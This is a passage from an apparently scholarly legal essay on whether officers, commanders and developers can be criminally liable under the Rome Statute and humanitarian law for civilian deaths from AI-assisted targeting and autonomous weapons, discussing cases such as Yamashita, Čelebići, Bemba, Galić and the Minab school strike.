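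Some approvers, however, may have avoided finding out. Criminal lawyers call this wilful blindness. It means that a person realizes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it in order to deny knowing about it. Tim McFarland, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, has proposed interpreting "knowledge" in Article 30 to include wilful blindness. According to Coco, no ICC judgment had adopted that interpretation by 2023. Coco adds that even an officer whom judges treat as knowing might lack the further intent to make civilians the object of the attack.

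Wilful blindness would apply to an officer who saw the footage icon flash a warning, guessed what it meant and closed the window, but not to the duty officer, who skipped the footage for lack of time, without planning to deny anything later.

### Ten per cent of twenty targets

An approver who knows a program's error rate knows something about his own decisions, although it is not clear what. Take a program that proposes a wrong target 10 per cent of the time, the rate Israeli officers reported for Lavender. The approver knows the rate. He passes 20 proposals without any check that would catch an error, and the errors are independent of each other, so that one wrong entry makes the next no more or less likely to be wrong. Then

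P(at least one wrong) = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.12 = 0.88

He has an 88 per cent chance of having approved at least one wrong target, and on average he will have approved two, but the chance that any single file is wrong is still only 10 per cent. If the duty officer approved all sixty waiting entries, the chance of at least one wrong target would be 99.8 per cent, a near certainty.

There is a good argument that none of this amounts to knowledge of a crime. Prosecutors charge a particular attack, and on each one the approver thinks, correctly, that the target is probably lawful. Prosecutors cannot rely on the phrase "the ordinary course of events", because in Article 30 it applies to consequences, and civilian status is a circumstance that either exists or does not exist when he approves the strike. Similarly, it makes sense to believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose while knowing that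 one will win. The contrary view would also make a criminal of any general in a long war, since he can be sure that some of his strikes will hit the wrong building, however careful his staff are. Humanitarian law does not make him a criminal for that.

In the argument for conviction, the approver is like a shopkeeper who sells sixty bottles of wine knowing that about six are poisoned. The shopkeeper cannot say which customers will die, and each one will probably be fine, but nobody would accept that he did not know he was poisoning people. Not knowing who the victims will be is no defence when he knows there will be some. Similarly, if the approver signs the whole target list at once, his act is to approve the list, and he is aware that it contains civilians.

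Whether that would be enough for a conviction depends on an older dispute, which Coco reports. The scholar Héctor Olásolo reads Article 30 as covering a person who doesn't want the forbidden result but accepts it as a necessary consequence of pursuing his main aim. That describes the shopkeeper, and arguably the officer with his list. Kai Ambos, another leading writer on international criminal law, holds that the attack must be aimed at harming civilians, so in his view no amount of statistics would be enough.

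The "yes" answer seems right for someone who actually decides about a series, such as an officer who accepts a list wholesale or sets the score above which names go forward. It is much weaker for an approver who decides on each file separately. The general differs from both because his remaining errors are those that feasible checks failed to catch. That difference matters morally and under the rule on precautions, but it has no obvious place in Article 30, because avoidable and unavoidable errors can be equally certain to happen.

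The calculation also depends on errors being independent, and real errors often are not. One outdated file can corrupt a whole group of entries. In the extreme case, all twenty entries are wrong or all twenty are right, and the chance of at least one error falls from 88 to 10 per cent, though the average number of errors is still two. An officer who discovers one wrong address then has good reason to distrust the others, and if he carries on he begins to look reckless.

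A court that follows Galić does not need the series. The approver foresaw a one-in-ten risk for every target, and the judges would have to decide whether he was justified in taking it, with no rule setting an acceptable level of risk. Bo finds wide disagreement on whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make a weapon unlawful in itself. It is also unclear whether knowing an average error rate amounts to foreseeing a risk. Jonathan Kwik speaks of "generic risk-taking", which Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, explains as acting on a vague awareness of possible harm without a concrete understanding of the system's limits. Kwik recommends rigorous technical training for commanders, which would also make it harder for them to claim that they did not foresee the danger.

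### A skipped check as evidence

An attacker who skips a feasible check of the target breaks the rule on precautions, but Bo notes that neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes this a crime. Skipping the check can still matter in a criminal trial, because the Elements of Crimes allow judges to infer intent and knowledge from the facts and circumstances.

The strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed at least 175 people, most of them children. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) sets out Bo's view that human error was central to the case and that AI was unlikely to have been the main cause. The school had once been part of a military base, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. Satellite images showed play areas and sports fields. According to press reports on the first inquiry, officers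 nevertheless used outdated data.

Bo argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires, even though the failure is not a war crime in itself. In this case, Bo finds the failure so apparent and the result so foreseeable that it would be hard to deny that those responsible either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

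The argument about accepting a risk is much more convincing than the argument about intent. Outdated data would naturally explain why someone sincerely believed a school was a barracks, and that belief excludes intent. In a joint statement that Kumar reports, more than a hundred American experts on international law were more cautious. They found that the strike probably violated humanitarian law and could be a war crime if evidence emerged that those responsible were reckless.

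An officer who skips a check may not have cared what he would find, or he may have assumed there was nothing to find. Prosecutors have to rule out the second, innocent explanation. They are in a good position to do so if the check took seconds, the officer normally did it, and something about this target had made him hesitate, but in a bad one if nobody on his shift ever did the check. A log of what he looked at would often show which explanation is true. If it shows that the duty officer opened that morning's footage, watched the children for ten seconds and then approved the strike, he will struggle to claim ignorance.

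Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, goes further and proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" for commanders who authorize high-risk decision-support systems or fail to prevent their use. They would be liable unless they showed due diligence. This would address cases where nobody can reconstruct how the software worked, since the burden of proof would fall on the people who chose it. But Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof and any "onus of rebuttal", so the ICC could hardly adopt the presumption without an amendment. On the narrow reading of Article 30, proof of recklessness would not be enough for a conviction anyway.

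### When the weapon selects the target

With an autonomous weapon, there may be no approver, and even the first element of the crime, the act, is in doubt. If a drone selects a bus that nobody had in mind, it is not clear that any person directed an attack on it.

The Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy treats an act as a purely physical event, so a robot that moves its arm has acted, whether or not anyone willed it. Gaeta rejects this as a basis for criminal responsibility. On the traditional view, an act is a movement, or a failure to move, that expresses a person's will, and an algorithm only carries out what its developers set up. Some countries follow a different theory, which defines an act as conduct with social meaning, but present-day AI has not acquired enough social meaning to meet that definition either.

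Gaeta argues that the user of the weapon performs the act, because whoever uses it in an attack directs, makes or launches that attack, even if the algorithm identifies and selects the target. This holds even if the weapon malfunctions. If a conventional missile veers off and hits a clinic, the soldier who fired it has still carried out an attack, and the remaining question is what he knew. Gaeta finds support in the Elements of Crimes, which lists directing an attack and the civilian character of its object as separate elements. That separation would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at".

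The comparison with the missile is imperfect. A stray missile misses the target its user chose, whereas an autonomous weapon that strikes a bus may be working as its makers intended and have classified the bus wrongly. But the user still chose to release a weapon that would do the classifying, and releasing it is a human act at a specific time and place. Gaeta's position therefore seems sound, but it settles little, because the user may have performed the act and still be innocent if he had no idea that the weapon would attack a bus.

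Bo worries that judges may forget the second step. In aviation, control moved to automated systems while pilots were still blamed for accidents, and the same has happened to drivers in some cases involving self-driving cars. Gaeta mentions the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot who was convicted over a 2019 crash near Los Angeles that killed two people. That driver had a duty to watch the road, and the system was only meant to assist. But an operator supervising a fast weapon may have no realistic chance to intervene.

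Convicting him is harder still if, like an operator Bo describes, he could have stopped an attack and merely failed to do so. Most national systems criminalize an omission if the person had a duty to act, and Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute has no general clause on omissions, and its drafters deleted a provision on them, so scholars disagree about whether the ICC could convict him. Even where the law allows conviction, he must have been able to do what the duty required. Bo thinks humanitarian law does impose the duty, because the rule that attackers must suspend an attack they expect to be unlawful applies to those who carry it out. Superiors who fail to control their subordinates fall under a separate doctrine, command responsibility.

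### The machine as instrument or accomplice

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime "through another person", even if that other person is not criminally responsible. This is called indirect perpetration. The textbook case is someone who gives a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is medicine. Zamani credits Gaeta with the idea of extending the doctrine to autonomous weapons, treating them as "unwitting intermediaries" for whoever controlled the circumstances and foresaw the likely outcome.

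The wording of the Rome Statute weighs against treating someone who uses an autonomous weapon as an indirect perpetrator, because a weapon is not "another person" and the Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy. The extension would also add very little. If the weapon is only an instrument, it resembles a rifle, and the person who uses a rifle is the direct perpetrator. Gaeta argued in 2024 that the same is true of autonomous weapons. The main obstacle is that an indirect perpetrator needs the same intent and knowledge as any other perpetrator, and foreseeing a "likely" outcome falls short of the near certainty required in Bemba.

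The doctrine fits much better when the approver is the instrument. Suppose an analyst knows that the block of flats is full of families, wants it destroyed, and so leaves the false entry at the top of the list for the duty officer to approve. The officer is innocent, and the analyst has committed the crime through another person in the ordinary sense.

Scharf and Bazzy propose that judges treat decision-support systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and convict the humans around them as accessories, meaning people who help others commit a crime. Anyone who knowingly relies on a system in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely would be liable, from the operator to the officials who bought the system and, more controversially, its developers. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability because they think serious crimes should require fault, and they hope to avoid the need for a new treaty.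 They argue that accessory liability would remove the temptation to stay ignorant of how a system works.

Scharf and Bazzy's main precedent is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped to supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him as an accessory, under the provision on contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Scharf and Bazzy read the judgment as taking a flexible approach that puts contribution and causation ahead of mental state, and they compare the weapons he helped to supply with software that makes unlawful strikes possible.

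The comparison fails because a program has no purpose that anyone could share or know about. The men who attacked Bogoro meant to kill civilians, and Katanga knew it. Scharf and Bazzy themselves write that AI lacks the capacity for agency or intent. If the approver made an honest mistake and the program has no mind, nobody has committed the crime to which the others would be accessories. Zamani also reads the Katanga judgment as confirming the strict view of Article 30, which excludes recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. At one point Scharf and Bazzy extend liability to people who "should have known" what their contributions enabled, which is a negligence standard and even further from Article 30.

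Concern about the people behind a deficient review procedure is fair, but they can be liable as accessories only if a person in the chain has committed the crime. If a commander orders the bombing of buildings he knows to be homes, an approver who also knows this and signs to help him is guilty too, even if a program put the addresses on the list.

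## Can a commander be guilty of failing to control a machine?

A commander can be guilty of a war crime that he neither ordered nor wanted, if his subordinates committed it and he failed to prevent it or to have them punished. Lawyers call this command responsibility, or superior responsibility when it extends to civilian leaders. It seems to suit the strike on the block of flats, since the commander who set the daily number of targets had more influence over what happened than the officer who signed. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) notes that prosecutors have often relied on the doctrine when they could not prove a leader's direct part in a crime. They also have less to prove about a military commander's state of mind, because it can be enough that he should have known about the crime.

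### From Manila to the Rome Statute

In 1945 an American military commission in Manila tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese army commander in the Philippines, for failing to control his troops while they massacred thousands of civilians. No direct evidence showed that he had ordered the killings or heard of them, and the American advance had cut many of his communications. The commission reasoned that crimes on such a scale must have had his permission or his secret orders, and it sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and had then condemned him for losing it.

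Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission convicted Yamashita for what he must have known or only for his rank. Additional Protocol I made knowledge an explicit condition in 1977. Under it, superiors are responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that he was committing one, and did not do what was feasible to stop or punish it.

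The Yugoslavia tribunal gave the doctrine its modern form in 1998, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp, where Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces had killed, tortured and raped Serb detainees. The judges convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated the local forces, because he lacked effective control over the guards. Effective control means the material ability to prevent crimes or punish the people who commit them. In 2001 the appeal judges added that "substantial influence" over people is not enough without that ability.

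Article 28 of the Rome Statute builds on this. To convict a military commander under it, prosecutors must prove that:

1. he had effective command or authority, and control, over certain forces;
2. those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
3. he knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that they were committing it or about to do so;
4. he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crime, or to submit the matter to the competent authorities.

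The crime must also be "a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly. It is still controversial whether that makes causation a separate requirement (Coco 2026, *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*). Civilian superiors have more protection because they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

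The "should have known" test in Article 28 is stricter than the test in Čelebići, where the judges required that information putting the superior on notice at least be available to him. A commander who receives a weekly report on a targeting program's errors and never opens it could be liable under either test. If he never asked for such a report and nobody wrote one, he would probably escape liability under Čelebići, but a court applying Article 28 could still find that he should have asked.

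### Is software a subordinate?

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that a human's control over an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" a commander's control over soldiers. A commander can direct the weapon, limit where and when it operates, withdraw it or replace it. Spadaro answers that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, including cruise missiles, which nobody considers subordinates.

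The case law offers some support to both sides. At the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges listed signs of effective control over troops. Some apply easily to machines, such as the power to send forces to a place and withdraw them, but others make no sense for a machine, such as a shared ideology or the power to promote and discipline.

Spadaro's better argument is that commanding soldiers differs from using a weapon. A commander trains soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and where training fails, the threat of punishment may still deter them. Delegating a decision to a soldier also adds another responsible person to the chain, which delegating it to a weapon does not. Spadaro also cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. People may well come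 to treat such weapons as colleagues, but that does not give the weapons legal duties.

A decision-support system fits the role of subordinate even less well, because it does not carry out attacks. The duty officer came closest to being a subordinate who attacked civilians.

### A crime with nobody to commit it

Even if judges accepted a weapon as a subordinate, prosecutors would have to show that it had committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias think the physical part of a crime is enough, so a weapon that strikes civilians would meet this requirement. They compare the weapon to a soldier who is excused because of a serious mental disorder. If he shoots prisoners, a court may be unable to punish him, but the shooting is still unlawful, and the commander who let it happen can still be responsible. Spadaro replies that an excuse is an exception for someone who could normally be guilty, which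 a machine never can be.

That reply is sound, and the definition of the crime strengthens it. The disturbed soldier at least meant to shoot prisoners. Without intent, the crime of intentionally directing an attack against civilians becomes just an attack that hit civilians, which also describes many honest mistakes that humanitarian law tolerates. A court that ignored the machine's lack of intent could not tell a war crime from an accident.

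The Yugoslavia tribunal required proof that a subordinate was criminally responsible, even in cases where every suspect was human. In 2008 its appeal judges acquitted Naser Orić, the Bosnian Muslim commander in Srebrenica, largely because the trial judges had not established this for his one identified subordinate. So prosecutors can rely on the more lenient mental standard for commanders only after meeting the stricter one for a subordinate.

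A further problem is that no army can court-martial a program, yet the Bemba trial judges read Article 28 as imposing separate duties to prevent crimes, to repress them and to submit them to the authorities. Buchan and Tsagourias accept reprogramming or deactivation as a substitute for punishment, but Spadaro doubts that either serves any purpose of punishment, such as retribution or deterrence. Spadaro also argues that effective control is the ability to carry out the Article 28 duties, so a person who can never punish a weapon has no effective control over it in the legal sense.

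This last inference seems hasty. Article 28 requires only measures within the commander's power, and a commander who can switch a weapon off can prevent its attacks more reliably than he can prevent those of soldiers. The lack of an underlying crime is the more serious obstacle.

Knowledge is the easiest element to apply to a machine, because there are often written test results and error logs. But Coco notes that a system that learns may behave in new ways, and that it is unclear how much technical foresight judges would expect of a commander. Coco adds that a commander may not have effective control over a system that acts too fast for anyone to watch.

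### Officers who approve without looking

In most current cases the subordinates are people. Coco has no doubt that a superior can be liable for how human subordinates use AI, if he knew or should have known of criminal misuse and did nothing. Much of this fits the imaginary strike. The commander had authority over the duty officer, and he could have halved the daily number of targets or ordered his staff to open that day's footage. He could have seen in his own approval log that sixty entries were cleared in twenty minutes.

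But the duty officer, who trusted the program, probably committed no war crime, so his commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

This creates a perverse incentive. The more a commander persuades his staff to trust the program, the safer he is from conviction, because fewer of them will have a guilty mind. A commander who tells his staff about every error the program makes protects civilians better, but his subordinates then know the risks. If one of them keeps approving old addresses after a warning, a court that follows Galić could treat this as a crime, and a commander who saw it in the log and did nothing could be guilty too. On the narrow reading of the Rome Statute, neither would be guilty.

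Scharf and Bazzy cite an Israeli intelligence officer who recalled superiors demanding "Bring us more targets" after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Such pressure helps show what a commander should have known about the quality of the checks, but it does not establish the crime by a subordinate that command responsibility requires.

Sometimes the people in charge have the relevant facts themselves. Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander whom the Israeli army had located with an experimental AI tool for analysing audio. Someone approved the attack despite warnings inside the army that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. The case seems to show the opposite of Scharf and Bazzy's point that AI complicates accountability, because a person with that warning made a judgment about proportionality,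 and a court could examine that judgment without deciding whether the audio tool was anybody's subordinate.

Command responsibility works best after a deliberate crime. Suppose two officers, out of revenge, add a house they know is a family home to the target queue and approve the strike. The next morning their commander receives a report of what they did and files it without acting. He is liable for failing to punish them even if he could not have foreseen the crime, because the duty to punish is separate from the duty to prevent. His liability is the same whether or not a program passed the address to the pilot.

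### "Digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". They adapt three traditional duties of a commander: to train subordinates, to intervene against violations and to discipline offenders. The duty to train would mean designing, testing and regularly correcting the software. The duty to intervene would mean monitoring it live, with the means to override or halt it. Because the software is not sentient, discipline would fall on the people to blame, and investigators would use the software's records to identify them.

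The standard would be negligence, so commanders would be liable for what they should have known. Scharf and Bazzy stress the duty to seek out reasonably available information, which would bar a commander from blindly accepting a program's recommendations.

Scharf and Bazzy also call developers, procurement officers and operators "de facto" commanders, each with authority over a different layer of the system. They reason that a program filters targets before any officer sees them, so the people who chose its training data and thresholds have taken over part of the officer's discretion. In the imaginary strike, the de facto commanders would include the developers who never measured how the program handled stale records, and perhaps the official who bought it without asking about this.

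The proposal identifies the right people to question. It also avoids treaty negotiations, which Scharf and Bazzy fear might weaken the Geneva Conventions. But "commander" has a legal meaning that most of these people do not meet. A procurement officer who signed a contract two years ago cannot stop tonight's strike or punish anyone for it. He has influence, which the Čelebići appeal judges held to be insufficient. Most developers are civilians, and Article 28 does not allow the conviction of civilian superiors for negligence. (Whether developers can be liable as accessories is a separate matter.)

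Guido Acquaviva objects to the doctrine itself. As Scharf and Bazzy summarize the objection, Article 28 is centred on human beings, so it is hard to use it to attribute an autonomous weapon's conduct to anyone, and a responsibility gap may remain. In *Crimes without Humanity?* (2023), Acquaviva adds that technologies such as self-coordinating drone swarms make it harder to link a person's conduct causally to the harm, and concludes that the law needs new frameworks. Scharf and Bazzy cite the objection in a footnote and respond with the label "digital subordinate", but they also place all discipline on humans. That concedes much of Acquaviva's point, because a subordinate whom nobody can discipline is hardly a subordinate in the sense of Article 28.

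Judges at the ICC would also face Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which forbids them to extend crimes by analogy and requires them to construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Scharf and Bazzy could reply that Article 28 defines a form of responsibility rather than a crime, but Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert argued in a 2012 opinion that strict construction covers forms of responsibility as well. Even without Article 22, it would be a great stretch to read "forces" as including software. A defendant is entitled to know what the law forbids before he acts, and a commander reading Article 28 today would not learn that his forces include a ranking program.

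Legislators could avoid the analogy by creating a new offence. Coco notes that some commentators see superior responsibility as a separate offence of failing to act. On that view, it could grow into a general duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including where AI is involved, though Coco thinks this might need significant legal development. But a separate offence can still depend on a subordinate's crime, as Germany's offence of negligent supervision by commanders does. To cover the strike on the block of flats, a legislature would have to drop that condition and punish the careless organization of attacks directly.

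### Miller's reverse proposal

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, turns the question around. Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the commander's duties to define "meaningful human control", which the United States had criticized as ambiguous. On this definition, it is the control necessary for responsible command. A commander does not control every pull of a trigger. She controls an operation, and must take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent violations in it. An autonomous weapon is therefore under meaningful control if its design allows commanders to:

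- understand its capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces;
- limit, at the least, when and where it operates;
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller tests this on an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander may send it to a stretch of road far from any town when there is little civilian traffic, and block the road to civilians. Nearer the towns, she may need to mark areas where it must not fire. If it cannot distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, a person must supervise it there. The commander must also be able to set it in advance to stop attacking if enemy jamming cuts the link to its supervisor. She needs more control the more often the weapon errs and the more civilians are nearby.

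Miller distinguishes a first accident from a repeated one. A commander is not guilty if a well-tested weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, just as she would not be if a satellite-guided bomb strayed. But she must investigate, and if she keeps using the weapon in the same conditions without doing so, the next accident is foreseeable. The investigation requires software whose decisions can be reconstructed. Without it, Miller expects commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

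Miller assumes that an unintended action can be truly unforeseeable only once. That is right if the same error recurs in the same setting, but a learning system can fail in a new way in each new city. A commander also cannot learn from a first accident if she mistakes it for a successful strike. The army would have recorded the block of flats as another destroyed command post if nobody had visited the ruins.

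Miller's test is a more useful definition of control than most, because engineers can build to it and inspectors can check it. It also suits decision-support systems, although Miller sets aside weapons with a human "in the loop". An army that cannot tell its officers how the program treats old records would fail the test's first requirement.

Miller writes that a commander who fails to take the necessary measures may be criminally liable for the weapon's inappropriate use of force. As a basis for conviction, this has the same weakness as the digital subordinate, because Article 28 still requires a crime by a subordinate. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states both that command responsibility "fails when applied" to autonomous weapons and that it is a key mechanism for holding their users to account. A commander who knowingly deploys a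 seriously defective weapon may still be guilty as the person who launched the attack, if her state of mind meets the standard for that crime.

### Bemba and the distant commander

Even when prosecutors find a guilty subordinate, they must still show that the commander did too little. In 2002 Bemba sent troops from Congo into the Central African Republic to defend its president, and the troops murdered, raped and pillaged. ICC trial judges convicted him as their commander in 2016 and sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. They found that many of the crimes fell outside the charges, and that the trial judges had misjudged whether he took "all necessary and reasonable measures".

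Bemba had set up an inquiry, put some soldiers on trial, publicly warned his troops and written to the Central African prime minister. The majority held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. Judges must ask what was feasible and proportionate at the time, and may not simply compare what the commander did with a list of things he might have done. The majority also found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country.

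This gives the commander in the imaginary case a respectable defence. He can point to a training course, an accuracy test and a rule that an officer must sign every entry. To overcome this defence, prosecutors must identify a measure that was within his power and reasonable given what he knew then. Showing that blind checks or a smaller list would have worked better is not enough.

Distance should help a general today much less than it helped Bemba. Yamashita had lost contact with many of his troops, and Bemba depended partly on another country's authorities to investigate. A general today may be a thousand kilometres from the officers who approve targets and still see each approval as it happens. He can open any file, or halve the day's target list with one message. He will find it hard to argue that reading his own log was not feasible. He could more plausibly argue that a slower pace would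 have put his troops at risk, and the judges would then have to weigh a military need that had no close equivalent in Bemba's case.

### The warrants for attacks on civilians

The ICC has issued warrants that rely on superior responsibility for unlawful attacks. In June 2024 it issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of its general staff, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The judges cited failure to control their forces as one possible ground of liability. Just Security reports that the prosecutor's request in the Israeli case alleged both a common plan and superior responsibility. On 21 November 2024 the judges issued warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. Opinio Juris' *Prosecuting Netanyahu for International Crimes* (2026) notes that they found reasonable grounds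 to hold Netanyahu responsible as a superior for intentionally directing an attack against civilians. They made the same finding about Gallant.

On that part of the case, the judges said the material before them supported such a finding for only two incidents, and their public summary mentions no targeting software. They also treated both men as civilian superiors, so proof that they should have known will not be enough to convict them.

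By late August 2026 the prosecutors had still not asked the judges to confirm the charges against Netanyahu, the step that precedes a trial, according to Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (2026). In July Netanyahu flew to Washington over several ICC member states, according to Justice in Conflict's *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026), and nobody arrested him.

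In September Deputy Prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan said that her office had taken no step to withdraw the two warrants despite American pressure, the Egyptian outlet Veto reported in *Despite Trump's Pressure* (2026). By 9 October the United States had imposed sanctions on the court, which called them an attack on the rule of law. *The Sanctions on The Hague* (Adelson, 2026), on the Israeli site ynet, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened to "put an end" to the court while hoping for a diplomatic solution. If the charges reach a hearing, the judges will have to decide what information "clearly indicated" to a politician who was far from the targeting decisions that soldiers were attacking civilians.

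## Does the law ask for real deliberation or only for approval?

An attack can breach humanitarian law even if nobody had the guilty mind that a war crime requires. The duty officer who approved the strike on the block of flats may have broken the law without committing a war crime. The law may have required him to weigh the target or see that somebody had. Or it may have required only that a person with authority approve a target that a reasonable officer could also have approved.

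### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions that attackers must take. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on the girls' school in Minab, treats the article as custom that binds the United States as well. It opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. It then gives "those who plan or decide upon an attack" these tasks:

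- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it;
- take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it;
- refrain from deciding to launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

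Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The article ends with a similar duty to take reasonable precautions at sea and in the air, and states that nothing in it authorizes attacks on civilians.

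How much checking the law requires depends on what is "feasible", which Britain, when it ratified the Protocol, defined as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations. A platoon under fire therefore has to do less checking than a headquarters with a month to prepare. At Minab the target was a fixed site that American forces could observe, yet officers reportedly took its coordinates from an old Defense Intelligence Agency record without checking it against current satellite images. Just Security finds this hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible", and regards the failure to verify as a separate breach from hitting a school.

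Three missiles struck the school compound. According to the same analysis, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first, and the second hit that room. If the navy had programmed all three in advance and nobody reassessed the target between them, the duty to suspend an attack had little chance of working, because no reason to suspend it could become "apparent" if nobody was checking. The general duty of constant care matters here because it applies throughout an attack, not only until approval.

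The phrase "plan or decide" covers more people than the duty officer. He decided on the strike, but the commander who set the daily number of targets played a large part in planning it, as arguably did the staff who chose which database the program would read. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it accepted these duties only for commanders of battalions or larger units, though it later withdrew the reservation. Other states wanted the article to bind junior officers too, because junior officers sometimes make very serious decisions.

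### The reasonable commander

Courts do not judge attackers by what came to light afterwards. In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic, whose German army was retreating through northern Norway, ordered the destruction of homes and other buildings across Finnmark to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal in Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in 1948, although it convicted him of others. The judges thought the destruction might well have been unnecessary in hindsight, but that they had to judge his decision by how the situation had appeared to him. Lawyers now call this the Rendulic rule.

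The rule protects people from being judged in hindsight, but it does not excuse them for ignoring information they had. In the Galić case, the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor called this person the "reasonable military commander". Under this test, two competent commanders could disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying a command post would justify, and could both be within the law.

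"Available" information presumably includes more than what a person read. That morning's drone footage of the block of flats was in the army's files, and the officer's unit could have opened it in seconds. A reasonable commander would have known about the children in the courtyard, so the officer's ignorance does not make the strike reasonable.

The United States gives attackers somewhat more protection. It accepts that an attack satisfies the duty of distinction if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. Just Security points out that the dispute is then about what counts as reasonable, and that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful.

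### If the approver never thought

Lawyers can read the reasonable commander standard in two ways. On an objective reading, a strike is lawful if a hypothetical reasonable commander would have ordered it on the available information, whatever the officer who approved it actually thought. On a deliberative reading, somebody must actually verify the target and anticipate the harm, so an approval without those steps is already a breach, even if the bomb hits a real command post.

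The wording on proportionality favours the objective reading. The treaty forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, without specifying who does the expecting. In the Galić formula, the expectation is that of a hypothetical person who makes reasonable use of the available information. Judges need an external standard because otherwise a commander who sincerely believed that a radio was worth two hundred lives would escape liability. Since sincere belief does not make an unreasonable strike lawful, it is not obvious why a reasonable strike should be unlawful because the officer did not deliberate, especially as the danger to nearby civilians is the same either way.

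But a standard for grading judgments does not remove the duty to make one. An appeal court would set aside a verdict a judge reached by tossing a coin, even if the verdict was correct. The Nuremberg judges gave Rendulic the benefit of the doubt for a decision made "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities", and an officer who considered nothing has a weak claim to the same benefit. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two scholars of international law, go further, applying the administrative law principle that officials with power over individuals must use their discretion in each case and may not bind themselves in advance. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful because these weapons carry out decisions that people fixed beforehand.

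The wording on verification also supports the view that the law requires real deliberation. "Do everything feasible to verify" describes an activity, and someone who approves a target without opening the file has not carried it out.

The best reply is that an army can verify a target even if the person who approves the attack does not. An analyst's two days of checking would count as verification even if the approving officer never opened the file. Article 57 binds "those who plan or decide" and does not require the last person in the chain to repeat everyone else's work. The American military lawyer Eric Talbot Jensen has also argued that states have not agreed that a human must make each decision to select and engage a target.

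This reply is right about the officer's mind but does not help when nobody did the work. The sensible conclusion is that the answer differs between the duties. Verification requires acts, which a staff may divide among its members. Proportionality has an objective standard, but applying it requires facts about who is in the building, which somebody has to collect. An approver who never thought about a target may therefore rely on colleagues who did, but he has nothing to rely on if each colleague assumed that another had checked, as in the imaginary strike.

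The two readings give the same answer for that strike, because a reasonable commander would have opened the footage and refused. They differ when the target turns out to be lawful. Suppose a program is right nine times out of ten and officers approve a hundred of its proposals without examining them. On the objective reading, about ninety of those strikes raise no issue, and the army breaks the law only in some or all of the other ten. On the deliberative reading, the procedure was unlawful from the first approval, and an inspector could object before anyone died. This is a good practical reason to prefer the deliberative reading for verification, though someone would have to look for such breaches, because people are unlikely to complain about a strike on a real command post.

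### Software that advises on proportionality

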